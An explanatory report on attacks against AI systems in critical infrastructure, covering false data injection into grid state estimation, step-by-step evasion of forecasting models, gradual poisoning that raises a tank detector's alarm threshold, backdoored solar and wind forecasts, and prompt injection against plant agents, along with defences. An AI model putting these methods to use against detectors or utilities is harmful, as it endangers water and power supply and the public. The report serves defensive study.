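# Security risks of AI systems in critical infrastructure, and why compliance frameworks struggle to cover them

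## Where AI runs in critical infrastructure and what attackers can reach

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as power grids, water supply, transport and telecoms. The companies and public bodies that run them use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, monitor equipment, advise staff and, in some plants, set the controls. An attacker who cannot break into a control system may now be able to feed its AI model a false measurement, corrupt the data the model learns from, or tamper with the model at a supplier. The model's wrong output can then move a valve or circuit breaker. One set of rules covers AI and another covers the cybersecurity of infrastructure, but neither fits AI models inside control systems well.

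AI already sets the controls at the Hwaseong water treatment plant in South Korea, which belongs to the public water company K-water. To remove silt from raw water, the plant adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump together and settle. Operators used to choose the dose from a laboratory test, a reference table and their own experience, and they needed more than half an hour to respond when the water changed suddenly. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the system that now sets the dose. Sensors measure the water's temperature, acidity, electrical conductivity and turbidity (cloudiness), and software sorts the water into one of ten types, such as "heavy rainfall" or "excessive algae". Models trained on one to three years of plant data then predict the right dose, and the system applies it without waiting for a person. The cycle repeats every one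 to five minutes. Similar models handle chlorine, ozone, filters and the inlet valves, eight processes in all. Shin lists 43 plants across the country with the system.

The savings are real, but estimates of their size vary. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* reports a cut of more than 4% in chemical costs. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, gives 14% for chemical usage, and Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* quotes an award citation that gives 19%. The three figures may cover different sites and years. They all measure efficiency, not how well the plant would cope with a falsified measurement.

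### OT, IT and the Purdue model

The pumps, valves, sensors and controllers at Hwaseong are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The company's email and billing run on information technology (IT). Engineers use the Purdue model to describe how OT and IT fit together as layers of an industrial site. Level 0, at the bottom, contains the sensors and actuators (devices that move something physical), and levels 4 and 5, at the top, contain the business networks.

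In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries in all published joint guidance on AI in such sites. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) includes a table of AI uses at each level, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
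|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that trains predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as the small industrial computers that run one machine | Light, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems and operators' screens | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
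| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past measurements) | Predicting maintenance needs; recommending actions to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data for threats |

Predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. To mislead a predictive model, an attacker has to falsify its numerical inputs, whereas a language model takes text, which can contain the attacker's instructions.

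In most of the uses in the table, the AI's output goes to a person on a screen. At the Hwaseong plant, the model's output becomes the dosing rate. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), the US industry body, whose leaders visited the plant, also describes AI as running the inlet valves, chemical dosing, filtration and energy use. K-water, which already depends on predictive models, has more recently partnered with OpenAI, a developer of language models.

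### How many utilities use it

Electric utilities use AI mostly for prediction and inspection. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026, and T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience* lists the most mature uses as asset inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. L.E.K. Consulting's *AI Breaks Out* reports that 62% of utilities use AI to forecast energy demand and 53% use it for predictive maintenance and asset monitoring. Both surveys come from consultancies with clients in the industry, and Deloitte's covers only investor-owned companies, so small municipal utilities may use AI quite differently.

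AI use is patchier in the water sector. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, an older study but the one with the best sampling method of these surveys, chose 49 large US water utilities at random and found that 12 of them (24%) had used some form of AI, as experiments or partial models rather than fully integrated systems. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, still found AI adoption in asset management "almost nonexistent". According to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA’s State of the Water Industry report*, 2,171 water professionals, about two-thirds of them from utilities, answered AWWA's survey in September and October 2025. AWWA reports that 56% of respondents expected some benefit from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and 49% said they had no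 policy governing the use of AI. Participation was voluntary, so the results may not represent the whole sector.

None of these figures shows how often AI controls equipment directly. *Market Insight*, a summary by the analyst firm Verdantix, describes real-time autonomous control of the grid as still limited for security, regulatory and operational reasons. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, sees AI moving from supporting roles into the control loop, the cycle in which a system measures a process and adjusts it. Lee adds that some operators are exploring AI agents (software in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools) at battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and so has a commercial interest in emphasizing the risk. But both accounts could be true if direct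 control is rare but growing.

Some regulators are only now finding out where utilities use AI. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that New York's utility regulator opened an inquiry in September 2026. Its order gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses. Some of these uses were already public. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, Consolidated Edison uses AI in inspections and customer service, National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up grid connections for large customers, and the New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone footage of vegetation.

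### Following one reading

When a storm clouds the water at Hwaseong, a turbidity sensor sends a reading to the SCADA system. The model uses it with other readings to classify the water and predicts a higher dose. The control system speeds up the dosing, and a new reading arrives a few minutes later. In a plant where AI only advises, an operator decides whether to accept the prediction before the dosing changes. An attacker could interfere with this process at several points, which are common to AI-controlled plants and are not known flaws at Hwaseong.

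The most obvious target is the model's input. Anyone who can alter the reading, at the sensor or on the network behind it, can change the model's assessment of the water without touching the model. Tampering with the training data is slower, but anyone who can edit the stored records can influence every later version of the model. CISA adds that gathering operational data in one place creates its own risk, since a thief can use it to plan a more precise attack on the process. The model itself is a file, and anyone who can replace it can change how the plant makes decisions about chemicals.

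The risk from vendor connections is easy to underestimate. At Hwaseong, according to Blue Dot Network, the lead contractor BizData headed a consortium of 16 smaller firms working on dosing, energy, maintenance sensors and video. Any supplier that maintains its product remotely needs access to the operator's network, and CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), from the training organisation SANS Institute, draws on 330 industry professionals. According to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, which gives some of the results, fewer than 15% of organisations had advanced controls on remote access, and only 12.6% could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems, with the gaps at Purdue levels 2 and 3. CISA's table puts most of the models that advise operators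 at those levels.

The last point exists only where the AI is an agent. An agent has tool permissions, which list what it may do, such as read a database, open a work order or change a setting. A planted instruction can make the agent do only what those permissions allow. An agent that can only read may leak data or mislead its user, while one that can write to a controller can move equipment.

Lee reports that a group called KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across US infrastructure, and that hostile groups have been copying configuration files and alarm data to learn how the physical processes run. In December 2025 another group, ELECTRUM, attacked small-scale energy producers in Poland, including the management systems for renewable power. Lee does not describe an attack on an AI model in either case. But an attacker would need to know which measurement drives which valve to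 choose a reading to falsify, and renewable energy management is one of the places where operators are installing AI.

### Why a plant is not an office

In a waterworks or substation, physical safety comes first and the process has to keep running, whereas office IT is usually most concerned with stolen data. An office administrator can unplug an infected computer, but unplugging a controller may cause the failure that security staff are trying to prevent. Equipment lasts for decades, and CISA notes that older machines often lack the standard data formats and computing power that AI integration requires. Patching is slow because operators often have to wait for a planned shutdown and then check that the new software does not disrupt the process. Control loops can also have strict timing, so a correct answer that arrives late may be useless.

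AI is a poor fit for plants that prefer to leave their controllers unchanged for years. A model loses accuracy as real conditions move away from its training data, a problem called model drift, so CISA advises operators to update and revalidate models regularly. Each update gives attackers another chance to insert a malicious file.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) see the adoption of AI as a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher this time. A failed AI control system at a utility might cut off power or water, whereas a failed model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert.

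### Three different problems

A workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes the malicious use of AI against infrastructure from the vulnerabilities and failures of AI inside it. CSET treats vulnerabilities and failures as one category, but they are worth separating because only vulnerabilities need an attacker to cause harm.

From here on, this report covers attacks on AI systems, along with failures that hide an attack or make it worse. Someone who falsifies a water plant's turbidity reading so that its model picks the wrong dose is attacking an AI system, though they may use no AI themselves. A gang that uses a language model to write convincing emails to grid engineers is attacking with AI, and its target may own none. If the water plant's model picks the wrong dose because this summer's algae are unlike anything in its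 training data, it has failed without being attacked.

From the control room, a model that someone is slowly poisoning and a model that is drifting both look like a model that is getting worse. To tell them apart, an engineer needs records of the model's inputs and outputs. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. That is a single opinion, though Lee makes the same complaint about industrial sites generally. False alarms make the problem worse by wearing operators down until they overlook a real one. Long reliance on the AI also makes it worse if staff forget how to run the plant by hand.

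In CISA's guidance, "safety" means only physical safety, while people who work on AI often use "AI safety" for harmful model behaviour of almost any kind. CSET's workshop found that the unclear distinction between AI safety and AI security was a substantial obstacle for operators trying to manage either.

### Names for the attacks

For the attacks themselves there is a common vocabulary, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Its latest version is a draft of 9 November 2026, Special Publication 2400-102, open for comment until 18 December. Hamin and four co-authors (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, arrange attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the model's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft builds on an earlier edition under the same title by Vassilev,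 Oprea and colleagues (2025). What is new is the weight on agents: NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and has given them their own index. (NIST now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, where nearly everyone else writes AI, following the US administration's usage.)

The draft's keywords include evasion, data poisoning, privacy breach and abuse. In plain words, and with three other terms that come up constantly:

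- An evasion attack changes the input of a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output.
- Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
- Prompt injection places text in material that a language model reads, and the model then follows the text as an instruction.
- A supply-chain attack tampers with a model, a software library or an update before it reaches the operator.
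- A privacy breach draws out information that the model or its owner should have kept confidential.
- Abuse turns a working model to a purpose that its operator did not intend.

Privacy breaches are a problem for plants as well as offices. CISA points out that a model can retain measurements it was trained on, such as voltage and pressure, which reveal how a site behaves.

A general AI framework is a law, standard or voluntary guide for AI across all sectors. The main examples are the EU AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Infrastructure operators already encounter them. CISA refers operators to NIST's framework, although CSET found that organisations were often unsure how to apply it alongside NIST's separate cybersecurity framework. Once New York's regulator has its inventories, it intends to judge the utilities' AI procedures against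 "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", so how well it assesses a utility's security will depend on how well those frameworks cover security.

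## Manipulated sensor readings and other false inputs

Power grid operators had to deal with false readings long before they used AI. A control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so its software estimates the grid's condition from many meter readings, a process called state estimation. Because meters sometimes fail, the software also checks whether the readings agree with one another. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can change the readings in ways that pass this check. The attack involves no machine learning, but later attacks on AI models have a lot in common with it.

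### False readings that agree with one another

Liu and colleagues start from a simplified model of the grid:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the true state of the grid, and e is the small error in each reading. H is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce, and it depends on how the power lines connect. The software finds the estimate x' that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx', which is the gap between the actual readings and those x' would produce. If the norm of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

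Now suppose an attacker adds false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is the error the attacker wants in the estimate. The estimate moves from x' to x' + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x' + c) = z − Hx'

which is the same as the old one. If the honest readings passed the check, the false ones will pass too, however large c is.

For example, if three meters measure the same quantity, H is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the average of their readings.

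| Case | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings | 50, 51, 49 | 50 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.4 |
| Attacker adds 10 to all three | 60, 61, 59 | 60 | 0, 1, −1 | 1.4 |
| Attacker adds 10 to the first only | 60, 51, 49 | 53.3 | 6.7, −2.3, −4.3 | 8.3 |

With a threshold of 3, the software detects an attacker who changes one meter's reading but misses one who changes all three, even though changing all three adds a much larger error to the estimate.

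In a real grid the attacker does not have to change every meter, because each part of the state affects only some of them. Liu and colleagues tried the attack on a standard simulated grid with 300 buses (points where power lines meet) and 1,122 meters. In most cases, changing 10 meters was enough to put a chosen error into one part of the state.

In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) acknowledge the obstacles an attacker faces. The layout of a grid changes with maintenance and breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside guarded substations, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong.

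The simplified model also leaves out some of the physics. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, repeated the attack on a simulated 14-bus grid with the full alternating-current equations. An attacker with exact knowledge of the grid shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees, and the statistic used to check for bad data stayed at 43.6. An attack designed with the simplified equations triggered the check unless the attacker knew between half and all of the grid's layout.

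### Searching for a harmful input

An attacker targeting an AI model usually has no formula like a = Hc and has to search for an attack instead. The model f takes an input x, which here stands for the sensor readings rather than the hidden state of the grid. In an evasion attack, the attacker looks for a change d, small enough to escape notice, that makes the output f(x + d) wrong. "Small" often means that no single reading changes by more than a set amount.

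Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, give a clear example. They trained a neural network to forecast hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. Factories can use a price forecast like this to move production to cheap hours. The attack then goes as follows:

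1. The attacker picks a wrong output to aim for, in this case a price curve turned upside down, so that expensive hours look cheap.
2. For each input, the attacker calculates whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would bring the forecast closer to that curve.
3. The attacker moves every input a small step in the helpful direction and trims any change that has grown past the limit.
4. After ten rounds, the attacker deletes changes that would look absurd, such as solar power at night.

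The harm was modest. Factories kept about 90% of their gains from flexible production when the changes were small enough to be hard to spot. Kortmann and Cramer also found that the direction of the error mattered as well as its size. This makes sense because a forecast that is too high by the same amount all day is wrong at every hour but still shows which hours are cheapest. A large error in a model's output can be harmless to an infrastructure operator if it doesn't change the decision that follows.

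### What the attacker has to know

To calculate the helpful directions exactly, the attacker needs full access to the model, including its structure and all trained parameters. Researchers call this white-box access, and Kortmann and Cramer assume the attacker has it.

An attacker with query access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but that is enough to estimate which way to change each input value. The attacker raises one value slightly, then lowers it, and compares the two outputs. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) use this method in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* on models that forecast electricity demand from 72 hours of weather and other data. With four weather values per hour, each round of the search takes more than 500 queries, which an operator who logs queries might well notice.

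An attacker with neither kind of access can build or download a substitute model, find a d that fools the substitute, and hope that it also fools the real one. In a plant this may be the attacker's only safe option, because a failed attempt on the real detector can set off the alarm.

Knowing part of a grid's layout can make an attacker easier to detect than knowing very little. In simulations by Hoque and colleagues, attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect because they made large, inconsistent changes. Other researchers are trying to reduce how much an attacker needs to know. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) trains a neural network to generate physically plausible false readings with limited knowledge of the system. In the cases it compares, the share of attacks that got past the classical residual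 test ranged from zero to about 91%, depending on the set-up.

### Why physics narrows the choice

Someone who attacks an image classifier can change each pixel separately, but sensor readings in a plant depend on one another. If more water flows into a tank than out of it, the level has to rise, and a pump that is off must show a speed of zero. A false reading that breaks such a rule is easy to catch, so the attacker has far fewer changes to choose from than the size limit on d alone would allow.

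But attackers can learn these rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) extracts them from data recorded during normal operation at SWaT and WADI, two small water plants built for security experiments. Its method looks for combinations of sensor readings that stay close to zero in that data, then accepts only changes to the readings that keep those combinations close to zero. As with a = Hc, a false input that follows the rules will pass any check based on them.

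### Tests on grids, water plants and cars

**Grid monitoring.** Hoque and colleagues trained a detector on 1,200 honest and 1,200 falsified snapshots of the simulated 14-bus grid. Their attacker could see the detector's score for each attempt and kept the variations rated least suspicious. Every false snapshot also had to satisfy the power-flow equations, so the attacker could not use arbitrary numbers. The detector's recall, the share of attacks it caught, still fell to 0.26. On untouched data, its F1 score was 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms.

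**Demand forecasts.** Chao and colleagues studied the hours after a blackout, when operators reconnect customers in stages and need to know how much power each area will draw. They altered weather inputs to the demand forecast and tested the resulting reconnection plans on a simulated network of 123 buses, divided into four microgrids. In one microgrid, changing four weather values left 81% of the demand without power, but in another the attack had no effect.

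The 81% result may have more to do with how little reserve the plan left than with the forecasting model. Reconnection failed because demand was 2,844 kilowatts, less than 1% above the 2,822 the plan expected. Ordinary forecasting error could easily be that large, but the study assumes the forecast is accurate when nobody attacks it. A gap of 21 kilowatts at an earlier stage of the same plan did no harm because the generators still had room to adjust.

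**Water plants.** The best-known early experiment, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019), targeted a neural network that learns to reproduce a plant's normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces the current ones badly. In data from WADI, an attacker with full access to the detector cut its recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of 82 sensors. An attacker who controlled only the sensors attached to a single controller, and did not know how the detector worked internally, cut recall to 0.36.

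Erba and colleagues also tried the much cruder method of recording normal readings and playing them back during the attack. When the attacker controlled every sensor, this worked extremely well, and in a simulated water network the detector's recall dropped to zero. It raised more alarms than no concealment if the attacker controlled fewer than about 95% of the sensors, because the recorded readings contradicted the live ones.

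A newer kind of detector judges each sensor by comparing it with related sensors. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) assumes that the operator has protected the most important sensor and that the attacker knows which others the detector compares it with. In one example from SWaT, the attack changed readings from a flow meter and a chemical analyser to mislead the detector about the water level in a tank, without touching the level sensor. Across three datasets from real sensor networks, attacks of this kind lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 36% to 50% on average.

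An attacker may be able to fool a car without touching a computer, by altering the road signs its camera sees. Many academic papers report that stickers on a road sign can hide it from a recognition model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested such stickers on four car models from popular brands. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on substitute recognition models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and substitute, 28 failed completely. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

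Wang and colleagues think one likely reason for the low success rate in the road tests is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker trying to hide a stop sign therefore has to fool the camera throughout the approach. The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because the attacker has to fool the camera only once. The road tests covered only hidden signs, so their low success rate is no reassurance about false ones.

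### Access the attacker would already need

The most capable attackers in these experiments have the least need for an evasion attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could get H by breaking into the control centre, but someone with that access may be able to disconnect power lines directly. Erba and colleagues showed that an attacker who can rewrite every reading in a water plant can replay old data, which requires no knowledge of AI. An attacker with white-box access to a detector has probably already broken into the computers of the operator or its supplier.

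Such an attacker can still use evasion to hide the attack. In Erba and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is already tampering with pumps and valves, and the false readings keep the alarm from going off. This could matter a great deal, because staff can only step in if they know that something is wrong. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), which includes a survey of real incidents, concludes that manual intervention has prevented contamination so far. The paper's own attack hides a change in fluoride dosing, but only in a simulation.

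An attacker can reach inputs from outside the plant without entering the control network. Chao and colleagues chose weather data because it often comes from third-party services over outside connections. An attacker could even tamper with the data before the weather forecast is made. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that carefully falsified observations can change an AI model's forecasts of extreme weather while the data look statistically normal. Attacks on outside inputs require less access, but their measured harm is also smaller or less certain. Kortmann and Cramer's factories kept most of their gains, and most of the stickers failed.

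Few of these results come from physical equipment. Erba and colleagues physically carried out five manipulations on the WADI plant. The detector caught four when the researchers left the readings alone and none when they disguised the readings. The researchers simulated the interception of the readings, though, and gave their attacker control of all the sensors. Wang and colleagues used real cars. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tested printed patches under traffic lights in real-world settings, but against detection models rather than a complete car. The grid, demand and price results all come from simulations or recorded data, and none of the experiments involved a working utility.

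*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), treats this as a general problem. Researchers tend to assume offline tests and transparent models, while operators have to keep old equipment running around the clock with models they cannot inspect. This mismatch can make defences look better than they are, and it can make attacks look too easy because operators' systems contain safeguards that a model tested on its own lacks.

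### Defences and what they cost

**Adversarial training** adds manipulated examples, correctly labelled, to a model's training data. In the 14-bus experiment of Hoque and colleagues, it raised recall under attack from 0.26 to 0.53, so the detector still missed almost half of the attacks. The F1 score on clean data fell from 0.89 to 0.84. Kortmann and Cramer cite two earlier studies that found the same trade-off in solar and wind forecasting. Erba and colleagues argue that the method does not suit detectors like theirs, which learn only from normal operation and not from examples of attacks.

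**Randomised smoothing** adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote of the outputs. It is mathematically guaranteed to be robust against small enough changes, though such guarantees have limits. On recorded grid data, Hoque and colleagues' detector scored 0.67 against an attacker who adapted to it, and smoothing raised that to 0.80. With smoothing, however, the detector raised a false alarm in 9.1% of normal half-second time windows. In continuous use, that would mean a false alarm every five or six seconds, which is too many for any control room to work with.

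Physics-based checks need less computing power but miss some attacks. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which uses them to keep falsified data out of a model's training, tested two sets of rules on 35 attacks recorded at SWaT. It counts an attack as covered if more than 1% of the data recorded during the attack break a rule. With five rules, the covered attacks made up about 10% of all the attack data. With nine rules, they made up 82%, but they were still only 20 of the 35 attacks. The share of genuine data that broke a rule rose only from 0.21% with five rules to 0.36% with nine. Someone also has to write the rules for each plant and update them when the plant changes.

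Some time-based checks flag sudden jumps in voltage angle, but an attacker can get around them by introducing the error slowly. Hoque and colleagues compared a time-based check with a physics-based one, which learns the combinations of voltage angles that occur in normal operation and raises an alarm when the grid leaves that range. On a simulated 118-bus grid, when the error grew by 0.02 degrees per step, the time-based check detected 14% of attacks and the physics-based check detected 48%. The physics-based check also raised false alarms in fewer normal runs, 1.1% compared with 6.7%.

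Slow attacks also have drawbacks for the attacker. On the smaller grid, an error that grew at this speed reached only about half a degree by the end of the run, and the physics-based check caught it in all 50 trials. Hoque and colleagues have not established why the same check did much worse on the larger grid.

Monitoring network traffic does not make up for these gaps. In recordings of real grid communications, a detector that checked only the outer layers of messages caught 98% of attacks that blocked reports, but only 11% of attacks that changed a reported value, because the value is inside the message. It also raised about six false alarms per eight-hour shift.

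Redundant sensors help when the attacker cannot reach them, but adding more sensors is not enough by itself. The two simulated grids of Hoque and colleagues had between 2.7 and 3 measurements for every unknown quantity, a ratio they describe as typical, and a consistent attack passed the residual check on both. Suppose the third meter in the toy example has its own protected connection. The attacker can then add 10 only to the other two, which gives readings of 60, 61 and 49. The estimate becomes 56.7 and the residual norm rises to 9.4, well above the threshold.

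The protected sensor has to be one that the check compares with the others, and the others still matter, as Xaviar and Ardakanian's attack on the tank-level detector shows. Authenticating every reading would go further, because the receiver could verify which sensor sent it and that nobody changed it on the way. Erba and colleagues agree that full authentication would eventually prevent their attack at the process level, but say it would hamper normal operations. They also note that older field devices support neither authentication nor encryption. An attacker who breaks into the computer that runs the detector could still change the readings after they arrive.

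## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Plants archive their sensor readings, and engineers later train models on them. An attacker who poisons the archive doesn't need to be present when the model makes its mistake, which may come months later.

### How operating records become training data

To build a model that can monitor a water plant for signs of attack, engineers export months of readings from the plant's data historian, remove the periods when something went wrong, and train the model to treat the rest as normal. They then choose an alarm threshold, test the model on records not used in training, and deploy it. When the plant changes, they retrain the model on newer records.

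An attacker who cannot edit the historian may still control a sensor, and the historian will record its false readings. Labels matter just as much, because a recorded attack that has lost its label becomes an example of normal operation. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that this can also happen by accident if engineers merge exports carelessly or misjudge when an incident began. A utility that trains on a shared dataset also takes in any false readings or labels from other contributors.

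Some vendors retrain models for their customers, who may see little of the process. CISA tells operators to find out where their training data is stored, who can change it and how vendors use it. In 2018 a cyberattack targeted a major US provider of load forecasts (predictions of electricity demand), according to *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025). The incident is evidence that attackers are interested in such suppliers, but it does not show that anyone has poisoned a forecast.

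Utilities that don't want to share their records can use federated learning. Each one trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them. *Clustered Federated Learning for Generalizable FDIA Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) applies this method to detecting false data in power grids. Because the records stay private, nobody else can inspect the data behind a bad update. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes malicious members who amplify their own updates to steer the shared model. The attack can work even when the server combines updates with a method designed to tolerate such members.

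### Making a model worse overall

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model less accurate. If an attacker inflates the demand figures in a utility's records, a forecasting model trained on them will tend to overestimate demand, and the utility may pay for power it doesn't need.

Ozbek and colleagues measured the damage that poisoning did to 11 types of attack detector, using data from the SWaT test plant. They added recorded attacks to the "normal" training data, in amounts equal to between 1% and 10% of it. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,800 snapshots, or 46 minutes of data at SWaT's rate of one snapshot per second.

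That contamination badly weakened some of the best detectors. A neural network that examines sequences of readings had the highest F1 score on clean data, but its score fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Three detectors that judge a reading by its nearest neighbours in the training data did even worse. Four simpler statistical detectors lost less than 0.07 at any level of contamination, but their clean scores were lower, between 0.73 and 0.81. A utility that picks the detector with the best clean score could easily end up with one of the most vulnerable to poisoning. Adding random noise to genuine readings did little harm to any of the detectors.

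The experiment may understate the risk because the researchers set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which a real attacker might also corrupt. But it may also overstate the risk because they split most of the data at random. Two moments from the same attack could end up in both the training and test data, so a contaminated detector may have learned from near copies of the attacks it was supposed to catch.

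### Teaching a detector to accept one attack

Staff may notice if poisoned training data makes a detector perform badly overall. A more careful attacker poisons the data so that the detector treats one dangerous condition as normal but otherwise still works.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) studies a detector that regularly retrains on new readings that did not set off an alarm. The attacker controls one water-level sensor and wants to report a level so wrong that the controller will overflow or empty the tank. Reporting that level immediately would trigger the alarm, so the attacker starts with a smaller error, waits for the detector to retrain on that reading, and then increases the error.

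Suppose a tank normally fills to 3.00 metres, and the detector raises an alarm when a reading is more than 5% above the highest level in its training data. An attacker wants to report 4.00 metres while the tank is nearly empty, so that the controller keeps the inflow shut and the pump runs dry. Before each retraining, the attacker reports a level exactly at the alarm threshold.

| Retraining rounds completed | Highest level in training data (m) | Alarm threshold (m) | Does a report of 4.00 m raise the alarm? |
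|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.15 | Yes |
| 1 | 3.15 | 3.31 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.31 | 3.47 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.47 | 3.65 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.65 | 3.83 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.83 | 4.02 | No |

No reading sets off the alarm. The result is much the same in Kravchik and colleagues' detector, where the threshold stays fixed but the model's prediction moves towards the false reading.

After the fifth round the attacker can stop. If the utility keeps all its old records in the training data, every later version of the detector will accept the attack too. If it trains only on recent months, genuine readings will eventually replace the false ones, though a smaller training set probably takes less effort to poison.

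Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven attacks based on ones recorded at SWaT. Their simpler method succeeded with six of the seven against every version of the detector they tried. But they assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. In most cases the attacker also had to feed it a long run of false data, often more than the original training set. During that time, natural changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator could notice it.

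Some fairly easy changes to the detector made the attack harder. A lower threshold forced the attacker to take smaller steps. Longer sequences of readings also helped but slightly reduced accuracy. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths worked best in a test on artificial signals. For the larger of two attacks, the attacker needed 8 poisoning samples to defeat one detector and 5 to defeat the other, but 62 to defeat both together.

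### Drift or attack?

On a chart, a threshold that climbs from 3.15 to 4.02 metres over five months looks like routine retraining to correct for model drift. Statistical tests can flag a change but are much worse at explaining it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In data drift, familiar behaviours become more or less common. In concept drift, the behaviours themselves change, so the old boundary between normal and malicious behaviour may no longer hold even if the data looks the same overall. An attacker who poisons the training data can imitate either kind, though concept drift is harder to see and does more damage.

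*Online AutoML* (2026) tested a standard drift detector on models for networks of connected devices while poisoning their training data. The number of alarms varied widely with the model and the type and amount of poisoning, so a burst of alarms does not identify an attack. The absence of alarms does not prove that the data is safe either, because *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) constructed data streams that drift without triggering common detectors.

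The best evidence probably comes from outside the data. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors or their own senses. Someone with a tape measure could resolve the question about the tank in a few minutes, but only if someone thought to request the measurement.

### Backdoors in grid and network models

Unlike gradual poisoning, which produces odd readings over time, a backdoor can have no visible effect until the attacker uses it. To create one, the attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen output, and the model learns this pairing along with its normal task.

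Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted backdoors in models that forecast solar and wind power a day ahead. The models' forecasts were almost as accurate as a clean model's unless the recent measurements contained a small trigger pattern, which made the models produce forecasts designed to mislead the software that schedules the local grid. With the trigger present, in the most complex of three scheduling tasks, the average cost (including penalties) across four simulated networks was 28% above that of the best possible plan, compared with 3% for a clean model.

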